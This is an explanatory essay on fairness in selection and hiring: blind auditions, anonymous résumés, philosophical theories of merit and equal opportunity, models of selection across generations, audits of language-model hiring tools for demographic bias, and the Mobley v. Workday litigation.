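In the 1970s and 1980s, most major American orchestras began holding auditions behind a screen, and some rolled out a carpet so that footsteps wouldn't reveal a musician's sex. *Orchestrating Impartiality* (Goldin and Rouse, 2000) studied the effect using the records of eight orchestras. Harvard Kennedy School's *Orchestrating Impartiality* puts the sample at 7,065 people in 588 audition rounds. The most informative comparison covers musicians who auditioned both with and without a screen, since differences between musicians can't explain the results. The table shows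 the share that advanced, with the number of auditions in brackets.

| Round | Women, screen | Women, no screen | Men, screen | Men, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, with no semifinal to follow | 28.6% (112) | 19.3% (93) | 20.2% (247) | 22.5% (187) |
| Semifinal | 38.5% (65) | 56.8% (44) | 36.8% (68) | 29.5% (44) |
| Final | 23.5% (17) | 8.7% (23) | 0% (12) | 13.3% (15) |

After adjusting for other differences, Goldin and Rouse estimated that auditioning behind a screen raised women's chances relative to men's by 11 percentage points in these preliminary rounds and 33 in finals, but lowered them by about 24 in semifinals. They suggested that committees that could see the musicians may have deliberately advanced women from the semifinals. They acknowledged the large margins of error but thought the evidence overall favoured the screen.

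NBER's *Orchestrating Impartiality*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that the screen raised women's chances in certain preliminary rounds by "about 50 percent", which matches the rise from 19.3% to 28.6%. Many people later repeated the figure without mentioning its uncertainty. The standard errors are about 7 percentage points for the preliminary rounds and 18 for finals, so both estimates are compatible with a small effect or none. The result for finals depends on four successful auditions by women behind a screen and two without one.

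*Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination* points out that only one p-value in the study's main analysis is below 0.05. It is 0.042, and it rises to about 0.33 after correcting for the eight tests. The statistician Andrew Gelman also said he couldn't work out how the researchers had calculated the 50% figure. The Jakarta Post's *Can blind auditions help women succeed?* (2019) calls this a fair criticism, but adds that noisy data don't prove that the screen had no effect or that orchestras didn't discriminate. The study is therefore weak evidence that screens helped women, and it can't show by how much.

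### Anonymous applications

A randomised trial in France gave a clearer result, in the opposite direction. Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon worked with the national employment agency, and firms that agreed to take part were randomly assigned to receive either ordinary or anonymous résumés. The sample covered 598 vacancies and 1,268 candidates, according to J-PAL's *Discrimination à l'embauche et CV Anomymes, en France*. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (2015) reports that firms were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates when the résumés were anonymous.

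They give two explanations. The first is that firms chose whether to join, and those that did may have already treated minority candidates relatively well. The second is that anonymity stopped recruiters from making allowances. A recruiter might count a gap in employment less heavily against an applicant who has faced discrimination, but she can't do this without knowing who the applicant is.

*Another look at blind auditions and sexism in orchestra hiring* (2019), by the American advocacy group Independent Women, cites a similar result from a trial with more than 2,000 managers in the Australian Public Service. The managers shortlisted fewer women when applicants' identities were hidden. The two trials suggest that anonymity removes whatever preference evaluators have, and that in some workplaces this preference favours the disadvantaged group. They do not show that anonymity would fail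 at a firm that discriminates against women or minorities.

Hiding applicants' identities can bring selection closer to merit if résumés describe everyone equally well, because recruiters then have no reason to make allowances and anonymity prevents favouritism in either direction. If past discrimination has left gaps in some people's résumés, making allowances for those gaps may be more accurate than hiding identity. Complete anonymity also rules out reserved places and minimum shares, because an employer can't apply them without knowing who belongs to which group.

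### One record, two explanations

Group B's record in the first example has two possible explanations. Managers may have missed half of the group's successes, or they may have been fair, and only 40% of its strong profiles and 10% of its weak ones did well. If the firm equalizes true positive rates, it hires all 50 strong profiles in either case. Of those 50, 40 succeed if the managers were unfair, but only 20 if they were fair.

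A correction can also create the unfairness it was meant to remove. If managers took 10 points off everyone in group B, adding the points back restores the right order. But if the managers were fair, adding 10 points ranks a group B applicant with merit 70 above someone outside the group with merit 75, even though the applicant with more merit should rank higher.

Hiring figures have the same problem. Kleinberg and Raghavan show how to estimate β from past offers. If a group makes up half of the applicants but gets a fifth of the offers, their formula with δ = 1 gives a β of 2. But the formula assumes that the groups are equally good, so it attributes the whole shortfall to bias. A real difference in merit could produce the same figures, and so could unequal noise. Emelianov and colleagues showed that a group can be under-represented merely because evaluators measure its members more precisely.

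The firm could get evidence from outside the record by hiring 25 people from group B with strong profiles and counting their errors at work instead of asking the managers for ratings. About 20 of the 25 should do well if the managers were unfair, and about 10 if they were fair. Even a trial this small would usually show which explanation is right, unless the same managers also decide who gets training and the easier assignments.

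## Whether merit should decide when starting points are unequal

Suppose the trial teaches the firm to measure merit correctly in both groups. The firm may still find that most of its best applicants grew up with money, because good schools, tutors and unpaid internships make people better at many jobs. Whether it should hire them depends on why merit should count.

### Why merit should count

The most familiar answer is that the best applicant deserves the job. In a version by the political philosopher David Miller, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on meritocracy, the premise is that people deserve rewards in proportion to what they contribute. A job brings rewards, mainly pay, and the best qualified applicant would probably contribute most in it. Hiring on merit therefore matches rewards to contributions better than other policies. An applicant who is passed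 over for a less qualified rival can complain that she has lost the chance to earn what her work would have been worth.

Carey (2024), in *Justice in Hiring*, objects that an employer can match pay to contribution without hiring the best person. The employer could hire a less qualified applicant at lower pay and give her a raise if she meets certain targets. Miller's premise can even count against the best applicant. If a job pays £40,000, and one applicant would contribute £40,000 and another £60,000, the first is the better match for the salary. Carey notes that Miller's view may oblige employers to reject overqualified candidates.

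Thomas Mulligan goes further than Miller and holds that justice consists only in giving people what they deserve, which for him means judging them on merit after they have had equal opportunities. His main evidence is that people of different classes, cultures and political views feel that distribution by merit is just. The usual objection is that merit depends partly on luck. Carey, following the philosopher Shlomi Segall, points out that the least qualified applicant may have worked the hardest. Mulligan can answer that equal opportunity would remove the luck of being born rich, but then his argument doesn't support selecting on merit where opportunities are still unequal.

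Efficiency is a reason to select on merit, regardless of what anyone deserves. Society is better off when it produces more, which it does when people do the jobs they are best at. Norman Daniels defended merit on this ground in 1978, but he cared about the output of the whole workforce, which isn't always highest when the best applicant gets each post. Suppose Asha would produce 10 as a designer and 9 as a fitter, while Ben would produce 8 as a designer and 3 as a fitter. Both want to be the designer. If Asha, the better designer, gets the post and Ben works as the fitter, the total is 13. If Ben designs and Asha fits, it is 17. Efficiency can also count against the better worker when colleagues are prejudiced, as in the case of Daryl and John.

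George Sher argues that selecting on merit is a form of respect. He holds that we should treat people as agents whose deliberate actions make a difference, and skills and qualifications largely come from such actions, whereas family connections don't. An employer that selects on merit therefore takes the agency of all the applicants seriously, including those it rejects. Carey replies that an employer already does this when it recognises that people's efforts have made them good enough for the job. Carey adds that the employer should also look ahead, because a job would help any of them to develop and use their abilities. But if the employer asks only who is good enough, a person who spent three years turning a good skill into an excellent one gets no credit for those years. Her claim to that credit is weaker, though, if her parents' money paid for the three years.

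Other philosophers think the nature of a job shows who should get it. Bernard Williams called it a necessary truth that ill health is the proper ground for distributing medical care. By similar reasoning, a job making widgets should go to whoever is best at making them. Joel Feinberg compared such judgements to seeing that crimson and orange clash, which leaves little to say to someone who doesn't see it. Jobs also have more than one purpose. Besides pay, Carey lists the chance to develop skills, contribute to society, work with other people and gain recognition. Even if the point of the job is to make widgets, it follows only that the person hired must be able to make them, and it takes a further argument to show that she must be the best at it.

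### The warrior society

Williams also gave the classic example of unequal starts. A hereditary class of warriors rules a society. Reformers replace inheritance with an examination in military skill, open to every young adult, but only the children of the wealthy pass, because everyone else is too badly nourished to develop the skills. The examination is accurate, since the wealthy candidates would fight better. It satisfies formal equality of opportunity, even though the poor have no chance of passing.

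The society could feed poor children, offer them scholarships to military academies and send coaches to every village. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on equality of opportunity, the complaint that only the wealthy have a chance would at some point start to seem unconvincing. Rich families would still own horses and hire fencing tutors, so their children would keep an advantage even if one could say that everybody had a good enough chance to become qualified.

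John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity doesn't allow even these advantages. It requires that people with the same native talent and the same ambition have the same prospects of success, whatever their family background:

P(success | talent, ambition, rich family) = P(success | talent, ambition, poor family).

Rawls's principle compares people by their native talent and ambition, whereas formal equality of opportunity compares them by the qualifications they have when they apply. Taken literally, Rawls's principle is extremely demanding. If some parents pay for a tutor, society must give an equivalent advantage to every other child with the same talent and ambition. Critics fear that this would require the state to interfere in family life. The entry suggests that a government could avoid most of this interference by spending much more on the education of poor children, without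 inspecting what anyone does at home. Rawls ranked the principle below basic liberties such as free speech and the vote. The Rawls scholar Samuel Freeman thinks Rawls meant something weaker, that everyone should have opportunities to develop their talents.

Fair chances over a lifetime don't guarantee fair decisions. Suppose a society has two groups of equal size and wealth, and each always favours its own members. The discrimination might balance out, so that equally talented and ambitious people from both groups do equally well. But every employer would still pass over better applicants from the other group. Requiring formal equality of opportunity as well would rule this out.

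### Effort within one's own circumstances

Rawls's principle accepts inequalities that come from differences in ambition, but children who never meet a warrior may not think of becoming one. In 1998, the economist John Roemer proposed a way to account for this. He groups people into types by their circumstances, which are the influences on success for which they aren't responsible, such as their parents' income and education. He measures a person's effort by their rank within their type. Opportunities are equal if people with the same rank do equally well, whatever their type.

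Suppose a poor candidate scores 55 in the warriors' examination, higher than 90% of poor candidates, and a rich candidate scores 70, higher than 60% of rich ones. By Roemer's measure, the poor candidate has made more effort despite the lower mark. Counting hours of practice might not show this. Poor children may practise less because they are hungry or because nobody they know has ever passed, and Roemer treats their low average amount of practice as part of their circumstances.

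Deciding what counts as a circumstance is hard. If types depend only on parents' income, a child's inborn strength is counted as effort. If they also depend on strength, temperament and upbringing, very little may be left to count as effort. As with the two nursing schools, rank within a type doesn't show who would do the job best, so the measure seems better suited to distributing training than to filling posts.

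### The remedy before selection

Meritocrats can agree that the warrior society is unjust without wanting to change its examination. They often compare selection to a footrace. The medal should go to whoever finishes first, and if some runners had a head start, the organisers should make everyone start from the same line. In practice, this means measures such as inheritance taxes and good public schools for poor children. On this view, quotas and preferential treatment are the wrong remedy because they select people on grounds other than merit.

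This reply addresses inequality at its source, but it does nothing for adults who are applying now. It also weakens the argument from desert. Meritocrats of Mulligan's kind accept that the winner of a race with unequal starts has no moral claim to the medal, so until the starts are equal, they can't say that the best applicant deserves the job. Efficiency is still a reason to select on merit, because the society needs capable warriors this year, just as patients need capable nurses. But an employer who appeals to efficiency is telling a poor applicant that other people's interests come before hers. That may be true, but it is harder to accept than being told that the winner deserved to win.

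Parents who win good positions can pass advantages to their children, so each round of selection affects where the next generation starts. The footrace comparison also leaves this out, because its starting line stays fixed once the organisers have moved it.

### Selection over many generations

*Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* studies this process with a simple model. Two groups of equal size have no inborn differences, and everyone is either a high type, who is likely to succeed, or a low type. A college has places for a share α of the population, which is less than half. It recognises types without error, admits high types first, and gives people of the same type the same chance of admission in both groups. Anyone admitted ends up a high type with probability p. A rejected high type has a much smaller chance of staying high, and a rejected low type stays low. The next generation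 inherits the resulting mix of types.

Groups that start unequal become equal on average in the long run, with a share αp of each group being high types (27% for α = 0.3 and p = 0.9). But with those values, the model's equations imply that about 86% of any gap survives each generation near the final balance, so halving the gap takes nearly five generations. An old advantage lasts longer the more a college education helps people. With p = 0.5, only about 41% of the gap survives each generation.

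Chance can also create new gaps between identical groups. If each group has about ten people and there are places for a tenth of the population, all the high types can at some point belong to one group. This rarely happens in large populations, so it matters more for promotions in a small office than for national university admissions.

A small change to the model makes the gaps permanent. Suppose that members of whichever group has more high types get some extra help if the college rejects them, perhaps through contacts. This raises their chance of becoming or remaining high types by ε. With ε = 0.03 and the same values as before, the equations settle at about 35% high types in the leading group and 20% in the other. If ε is at least

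2α(1 − p) / (1 − 2α) = 0.15,

the second group eventually has no high types and no college places.

A similar pattern appeared in simulations where ability was continuous and each group had 500 members. With a mean boost of 0.06 standard deviations of initial ability, the leading group took about 60% of the places. Adding places reduced the imbalance but didn't remove it.

The model leaves out much that could help a group catch up. It fixes the number of places and gives low types in the trailing group no way to rise except through college. The lasting gaps also depend on the assumption that help goes to everyone in the leading group and to nobody else. If real contacts work even roughly this way, equalising starting points once won't be enough, and good schools and similar measures will have to continue for as long as selection does.

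### When one group expects less from success

People may also prepare less for a selection if they expect to gain less from it. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the example of pay in *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection*. American women earned 83.1% of what men earned in 2021, and a woman who expects lower pay has less reason to compete for a job.

In their model, two groups have the same distribution of ability and face the same rule, which selects the highest scorers. Candidates can raise their scores through effort, and each weighs that effort against the value of being selected, which tends to be lower in the second group. In the simplest case, scores depend only on effort, and values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the first group and between 0 and ρ in the second. When there are many candidates, competition produces a single threshold t. Everyone who values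 a place at more than t makes an effort of t and gets in, and everyone else makes no effort.

Suppose the groups are equally large, ρ is 0.8, and the institution selects a share c of all candidates. The threshold then satisfies

½t + ½(t / 0.8) = 1 − c.

| Share selected overall | Threshold t | Share of first group selected | Share of second group selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.44 | 56% | 44% |
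| 20% | 0.71 | 29% | 11% |
| 10% | 0.80 | 20% | 0% |

The second group values success only 20% less on average, but none of its members are selected when one candidate in ten gets a place. At that level of competition, the effort needed to win a place is as large as the highest value anyone in the group puts on one.

Fair equality of opportunity handles this case poorly. Both groups have the same talent but the second has less ambition, so Rawls's principle as stated above permits the result, even though the second group may have less ambition because employers underpay it. Roemer's measure handles the case better because it treats a difference in average effort between groups as part of their circumstances.

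Celis and colleagues fitted the model to India's 2024 entrance examination for its institutes of technology. Of 139,180 male candidates, 28.9% qualified, compared with 19.4% of 41,020 female candidates. The model produces this gap if women value success about 12% less than men. But that calculation attributes the entire gap to how much candidates value success, and the pass rates could look the same if families spent less on coaching for daughters. The model also assumes that candidates are fully rational and that effort has one dimension.

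The researchers compare two remedies, admitting more people and making success more valuable to the second group, for example by providing affordable childcare. With the Indian figures, admitting more people was cheaper until women's selection rate reached 92% of men's, after which raising the value of success was cheaper. This ranking depends on costs the researchers chose for illustration. Reserving places for each group in proportion to its size would equalise the selection rates directly. In the model, it also leads the second group to make more effort on average, because its members face a lower threshold.

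### A lottery among the sufficiently qualified

Carey would change selection itself. In his view, employers should usually draw lots among all applicants who are good enough for the job. His argument has five steps:

1. Paid work gives people income and other goods that they can't easily get elsewhere, so employers need good reasons to turn applicants away.
2. Being the most qualified doesn't give an applicant a right to the job.
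3. Employers and the public need competent staff, which justifies a minimum standard. The right standard is the point at which an applicant's interest in having a chance outweighs the extra risk of hiring them.
4. Above this standard, the employer has already taken the need for competence into account, so further differences in qualifications don't matter.
5. If no other moral reason separates the remaining applicants, the fair way to choose is by lot.

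The employer could instead give the job to whoever would benefit most from it. The job might let one applicant join a partner in another city and start a family, and let another afford better healthcare. Carey thinks such benefits may not be comparable, and that an employer who tried to compare them would have to pry into people's lives.

Employers might object that they can't judge competence exactly, and that choosing the best applicant gives them a margin of safety. Carey would let them require a higher standard of competence. They might also fear losing business to rivals who still hire the best, so he wants the same rules to apply across an industry. He also allows exceptions for rare talents, such as a fashion company's lead designer, if a lottery would seriously harm the employer.

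Even with these answers, a lottery lowers expected performance. Suppose 141 people apply for a graduate role, and their merit follows a bell curve. The best applicant will be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. If half of the applicants are good enough, a random choice among them will average about 0.8 above it. Real selection methods are less accurate, but with a correlation of 0.5 between scores and performance, a lottery still lowers expected performance by about 0.9 standard deviations compared with choosing the top scorer. If only the top tenth are good enough, the difference falls to about 0.4.

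Whether the public should accept this loss depends on the job. Carey agrees that small differences in skill between surgeons may matter a great deal to patients, and he would allow hospitals to hire the best-qualified surgeons if qualifications reliably predict who will do the most good. He doubts that small differences matter as much among mortgage brokers or car salespeople, whose customers may sometimes even gain from dealing with someone less skilled.

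The fourth step is the hardest to accept. An employer that sets its minimum score at 80 still loses something if it hires someone who scores 80 instead of someone who scores 95. Choosing the higher scorer doesn't reduce the number of jobs, and neither does a shared algorithm. A lottery only spreads the chances more evenly. That helps if the same people would otherwise lose repeatedly, and Carey rightly says that it matters how long people have to wait for work. The case for a lottery therefore depends on how often the same people lose, and it would be weak in an industry where most qualified applicants soon find a job.

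A lottery also helps only some of the people who had a poor start. It gives a better chance to an applicant who became good at the job but couldn't afford the training to become excellent. In the warrior society, no poor candidate would meet the minimum standard, so none would enter the draw. Carey also allows employers to prefer qualified members of groups that are under-represented because of injustice, but this wouldn't help those candidates either, since they aren't qualified.

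### Learning about applicants' backgrounds

Popular support for merit, which Mulligan counts as evidence, depends partly on what people know about the applicants. *Can selecting the most qualified candidate be unfair?* (Goya-Tocchetto, Kay and Payne, 2024) reports five experiments with 3,318 participants in total. According to *Hiring the Most Qualified Candidate Might Be Unfair*, a press release reprinted by Lab Manager, participants in two of the experiments read about a firm that would hire or promote the most qualified candidate. Half also learned that one candidate had grown up with social and economic disadvantages and another with advantages. They rated the process as less fair than the other half did and thought it offered less equal opportunity.

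In two more experiments, participants who learned how a low income can hold back people's education and careers also rated selection on merit as less fair. In the last experiment, such information raised support for programmes to recruit people from more varied social classes. The programmes included removing the names of prestigious universities and companies from résumés and giving less weight to internships.

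Both liberals and conservatives changed their ratings, but conservatives were still more likely to consider selection on merit fair. In Richter (2024), *Equity in employment*, Goya-Tocchetto suggests that people rarely think about unequal starting points when they judge whether a process is fair. The suggestion fits Mulligan's theory, which requires equal opportunity as well as selection on merit. It is a bigger problem for anyone who cites popular support for merit as a reason to ignore how applicants became qualified.

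The press release gives the direction of these changes but not their size, so it doesn't show whether many participants came to see the process as unfair or only as slightly less fair. The experiments also didn't mention race. Goya-Tocchetto thinks the results might have differed if they had, because earlier research found that learning about racial inequality can make white conservatives defensive.

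The participants were judging a process, and people may decide differently when choosing a person. *Fairness and Merit in the Selection of Advantaged and Disadvantaged Applicants* (2023), a University of Chicago dissertation on college admissions and hiring, found that whether people favour advantaged or disadvantaged candidates depends partly on whether they are choosing between policies or specific individuals. A firm's managers could therefore agree on a policy and then want to depart from it when choosing between two applicants.

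## Whether AI hiring tools treat equally qualified applicants alike

Employers can test directly whether a hiring program treats equally qualified applicants alike by giving it the same résumé under two names, such as Emily and Lakisha. The program can evaluate the second copy without any record of the first, whereas a manager who has already judged the résumé can't judge it afresh. Researchers have run many such tests on language models, with conflicting results, and few of the tests show whether the programs choose good employees.

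### The paired test

Economists first used the method in audit studies of employers. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that résumés with distinctively white-sounding names got more callbacks than otherwise identical résumés with black-sounding names. To audit a program, researchers submit such pairs to it and compare the scores. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), for example, builds four pairs of one Black and one white applicant for each of 6,006 real job postings, or 24,024 pairs in total.

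Applicants in an identical pair have the same merit, however one defines it, so under the equal-chances demand the program must give them the same chance. The auditor doesn't need performance records and so avoids the problem of biased labels.

The paired test covers only the signal that the auditor changes. If a program marks people down for career breaks, both copies of a résumé with a break lose the same points, and the test finds no gap. Real applicants from different groups also differ in experience and education, so a program that passes may still select the groups at very different rates. A program that gives every résumé 70 points would also pass, because the test checks whether equally qualified applicants are treated alike, not whether better-qualified applicants score higher.

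### Preferences in both directions

Many earlier audits found that language models favoured white applicants. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews several. In one, models writing hiring emails favoured white applicants over Hispanic ones, though the result depended on the wording of the prompt. In another, which used more than 750,000 prompts about hiring and salaries, models favoured names that sounded white and female. In a third, which used 42 prompt templates, models gave Black women the least advantageous advice.

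*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found preferences in the other direction, with models favouring Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Interview rates differed by up to 12%. The paper tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several models with downloadable weights.

Other researchers found no reliable preference. Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical care. They planned 36 comparisons in advance. At the usual 5% level, one or two of those would look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests, and none of the differences remained significant. Chen and Xiao also detected no effect on shortlisting.

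Comparing only men's and women's names can also miss an effect that both have, so *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included résumés without names. A fast version of Gemini gave an underqualified applicant for a fraud-related job a lower score when the résumé had a man's or a woman's name than when it had none. A fast version of Claude gave a well-qualified applicant in human resources a higher score with either name than without one. An employer would see the effect only if some résumés had names and others didn't.

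Some models summarise applicants for a decision-maker instead of scoring them. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, analysed nearly a million such summaries from four models. Changing the applicant's name left the facts largely the same but slightly altered the evaluative language, mostly in extreme cases. When another model made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, these changes hurt and helped applicants roughly equally, so an ordinary audit might miss them. For example, if 10 of 100 applicants lose an interview when their names are changed and 10 others gain one, the average gap is zero even though the change affected the outcome for 20 applicants.

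### Why audits disagree

Studies disagree partly because some tests are more realistic than others. Earlier studies suggested that telling a model not to discriminate could remove its bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* found that such instructions stopped working once the prompt included a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers got better results by finding and neutralising the patterns of internal activity that represent race and gender in each model, which reduced the gaps between groups to below 2.5% in every test and usually below 1%.

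A strict cut-off can also make the same bias look worse. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a model adds a fifth of a standard deviation to everyone in one group. If the employer interviews half of the other group, it interviews 58% of the favoured group. The ratio of the two rates is 0.86, which passes the four-fifths rule. If it interviews only a tenth of the other group, it interviews 14% of the favoured group, and the ratio falls to 0.72, which fails the rule.

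Vohra and Ravikiran found that asking models to rank applicants rather than rate them changed the results about as much as the demographic signals did. A model that rates two copies of a résumé may give both 85, but if it has to choose one, a preference too slight to change the rating can determine the choice every time. Forced choices therefore detect small preferences well but can exaggerate their effect at a firm that scores applicants one by one.

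When a model must choose between two résumés, their order may also affect its choice. Suppose it ignores names and picks the first résumé 60% of the time. If an auditor always puts the white applicant first, the audit will show a 20-point advantage for white applicants. Showing every pair in both orders removes this error from the audit, but in real use the second of two equally qualified applicants would still have only a 40% chance of being picked. An employer could fix that by shuffling the résumés, which would give both applicants the same chance.

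### PopResume and effects that cancel out

*PopResume* keeps the differences in education and experience that real groups have, instead of using identical pairs of résumés, and measures how much of a gap in scores those differences explain. The researchers took the age, sex, race, education and state of American workers from a census survey, estimated their years of experience from another survey, and added typical names. This produced 60,884 résumés for nurses, teachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. Language models then rated each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100.

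The researchers divided the average difference between men and women into parts:

total = effect through qualifications + effect through proxies + direct effect.

The qualifications are education and years of experience, and the proxies are name and state. The direct effect is how much the score would change if the applicant's sex were different but the qualifications and proxies stayed the same. In the table, a positive number means the effect favours men.

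| Model and job | Total | Through qualifications | Through proxies | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, software developers | −0.03 | +1.63 | −0.78 | −0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, teachers | +0.98 | +0.83 | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, accountants | +1.08 | +2.03 | −6.21 | +5.25 |

GPT-4o-mini scored female software developers higher than men with the same record. An auditor who compared only average scores would miss this, because men gained about 1.6 points from their better qualifications and lost about 1.7 in other ways, leaving the averages nearly equal. For the teachers, the same auditor would wrongly suspect bias, since nearly all of the gap in average scores comes from qualifications.

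The researchers examined 120 cases across jobs, models, résumé formats and two attributes, race and gender. In 6 cases, the direct and indirect effects cancelled out, as they did for the software developers. In another 6, the only significant effect was the indirect one, through qualifications. The effects varied in direction. For example, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite rated male construction labourers 2.8 points below female ones, while Llama rated male accountants 2.3 points above female ones.

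Direct effects appeared in 49 of the 80 cases where the résumés had no photo and didn't state race or sex. This is puzzling, because a model given only the résumé has to infer an applicant's sex from clues such as the name, and the name is supposed to count as a proxy. The researchers sorted first names into male, female and neutral, and into rough age groups, so any information lost in that sorting could show up as a direct effect. The Gemini result for accountants looks suspicious for this reason, since its direct and proxy effects are large and nearly cancel out. Their sum, about one point in favour of women, is probably more reliable than either part.

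The effect through qualifications isn't automatically legitimate either. *PopResume* counts education as a job-related qualification even for construction labourers, but a court following Griggs would ask the employer to show that education matters for that job. The researchers also had no models with a known amount of bias on which to test their method, and they suggest building some.

Photos had the clearest effect. In 8 of 20 comparisons, adding a synthetic portrait noticeably increased the direct effect. InternVL2-8B, a model that reads images, rated male and female construction labourers within 0.1 points of each other on average without photos, but rated men 7.2 points higher when photos were included. Employers could avoid this problem by removing photos.

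### The applicant-tracking audit

A small difference in score may not matter to an applicant unless it keeps them off the shortlist. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, measured both score differences and lost shortlist places. They used language models to write 100 neutral résumés for each of five jobs, some relevant to the job and some not, and then nine variants of each résumé. The variants kept the skills and experience but changed signals of sex, origin, age, commuting distance, languages and disability.

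The program under test first used a language model to reduce every résumé and job description to a standard list of role, skills, education and similar items. A second model turned these lists into numbers and ranked the applicants by how similar they were to the job description. The audit applied nine measures to each of the nine variants and the neutral version. Of the 90 checks, 86 passed, 4 were borderline and none failed. The table shows five of the measures.

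| Measure | Range across the nine variants | Pass mark | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1 | +0.001 to +0.007 | At most 0.02 either way | All pass |
| Average change in rank among 100 applicants | 4.3 to 5.3 places | At most 5 places | One variant borderline |
| Share of the original top ten who stay there | 84% to 92% | At least 80% | All pass |
| Share of relevant applicants in the top 15 | 82% to 88% | At least 80% | All pass |
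| Ranking quality, which gives more credit for relevant applicants near the top | 0.78 to 0.84 | At least 0.80 | Two variants and the neutral version borderline |

The auditors found almost no change in scores, but applicants moved four or five places in rank on average. Many applicants must have had nearly equal scores, so a tiny change was enough to move someone past several others. The borderline variant for rank was an older woman with a disability, whose average score had risen slightly.

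The pass marks also make the result look better than it was for individuals. Between 1.6% and 3.2% of applicants moved into or out of the top ten, well within the audit's limit of 5%. But with 10 places for 100 people, even replacing the entire shortlist would move only 20% of applicants. At 3.2%, 8 of the 50 people on the five shortlists lost their places although their qualifications hadn't changed, which the equal-chances demand doesn't allow.

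Measuring only ranks would also have been a mistake. The program ranked each variant against other applicants with the same variant, so older women competed only with older women, and taking the same number of points off all of them would not have changed anyone's rank. The audit's version of the four-fifths rule would also have missed such a penalty, because it compares how many people keep their places rather than how many from each group get one. Only the change in scores could have revealed a uniform penalty, and it showed none.

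From a paired test alone, the auditors would have known that the program was fairly consistent but not how often it overlooked suitable people. The measures of relevance showed that, even with neutral résumés, it left 16% of relevant applicants outside the top 15. The published rates imply that there were 50 relevant applicants, so it missed eight. For the variants, it missed between six and nine.

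The reason applicants moved is less clear. Yashwant and colleagues ran the audit once, and each variant combined several traits, so they can't tell whether, say, age or disability made the difference. A language model also wrote the variants and may have changed more than it should have. The researchers propose checking for this by comparing each variant's score with the neutral one, but bias would produce the same differences. A better check would have the model reword the neutral résumés without adding personal traits. If applicants still moved four or five places, the cause would be the program's sensitivity to wording.

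### Whether high scores mean good work

Neither study shows that the applicants with high scores would do the job well. In the applicant-tracking audit, the researchers assigned the label "relevant" by design, without asking recruiters. *PopResume* has no record of anyone's work, so it can't show whether the men's extra experience justified the extra points they got for it. Li and colleagues did compare scores with later performance ratings, but only for a few employees at one company.

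When a program scores applicants by how closely their applications match a job description, a high score may mean that an applicant has the right skills, or only that she copied the employer's wording. An employer could find out whether the scores reflect skill by scoring all its applicants, hiring some without regard to the score, and comparing their scores with their later work. That way, it would see results for low scorers too.

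Applicants now often write their résumés with the same kinds of models that employers use to read them. If a model scores its own style higher, an applicant who uses that model has an advantage over an equally qualified one who writes without help, and tests that swap names would not detect it. Yashwant and colleagues say auditors need to control for this risk. They recommend using one family of models to write the test résumés and another to score them, and they plan to measure what happens when the same family does both. Their own program should be less affected, because the model that ranked the résumés had not written any of them.

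### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known lawsuit over AI screening concerns Workday, a California company whose recruitment software many large employers use. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, and others have joined him. He alleges that Workday blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him, according to Hale (2026) in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* describes the plaintiffs' claims of disparate impact by race, age and disability, and their request in November 2025 to add claims about sex. Workday calls the allegations false and says its tools look only at job qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.

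Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC had supported Mobley at that stage, citing guidance on AI hiring tools that was later deleted. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 to pursue the age claim together. Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* reports that she reasoned they shared the central question of whether the system had a disparate impact on applicants of that age.

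Her rulings in 2026 decided which claims and evidence could go forward:

- In March, she held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants, as HR Dive reports. She dismissed some claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, but let the plaintiffs revise them. Mealey's' *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026) notes that the disparate impact claims continued.
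- Around the end of May, the court ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the company doesn't have to hand the data over. The ruling appears in the case history in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.
- On 22 June, she allowed claims under California law even for applicants who live elsewhere, because the alleged conduct took place at Workday's headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) adds that she dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.
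- By early July, she had refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling before the case is over.

The June ruling also let stand a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through proxies such as gaps in employment. If it does, changing the names on résumés would not reveal it. An auditor would have to vary the gaps and check whether they predict how well someone would do the job.

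On 10 November, Workday asked the court to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's filings. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, but Workday argues that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. Employers choose whether to switch those features on. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data didn't include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

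Workday also argues that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence either way, because most applications fail everywhere. A more useful test would be whether older applicants did worse relative to younger ones at the 112 employers than at the others, which requires data on age.

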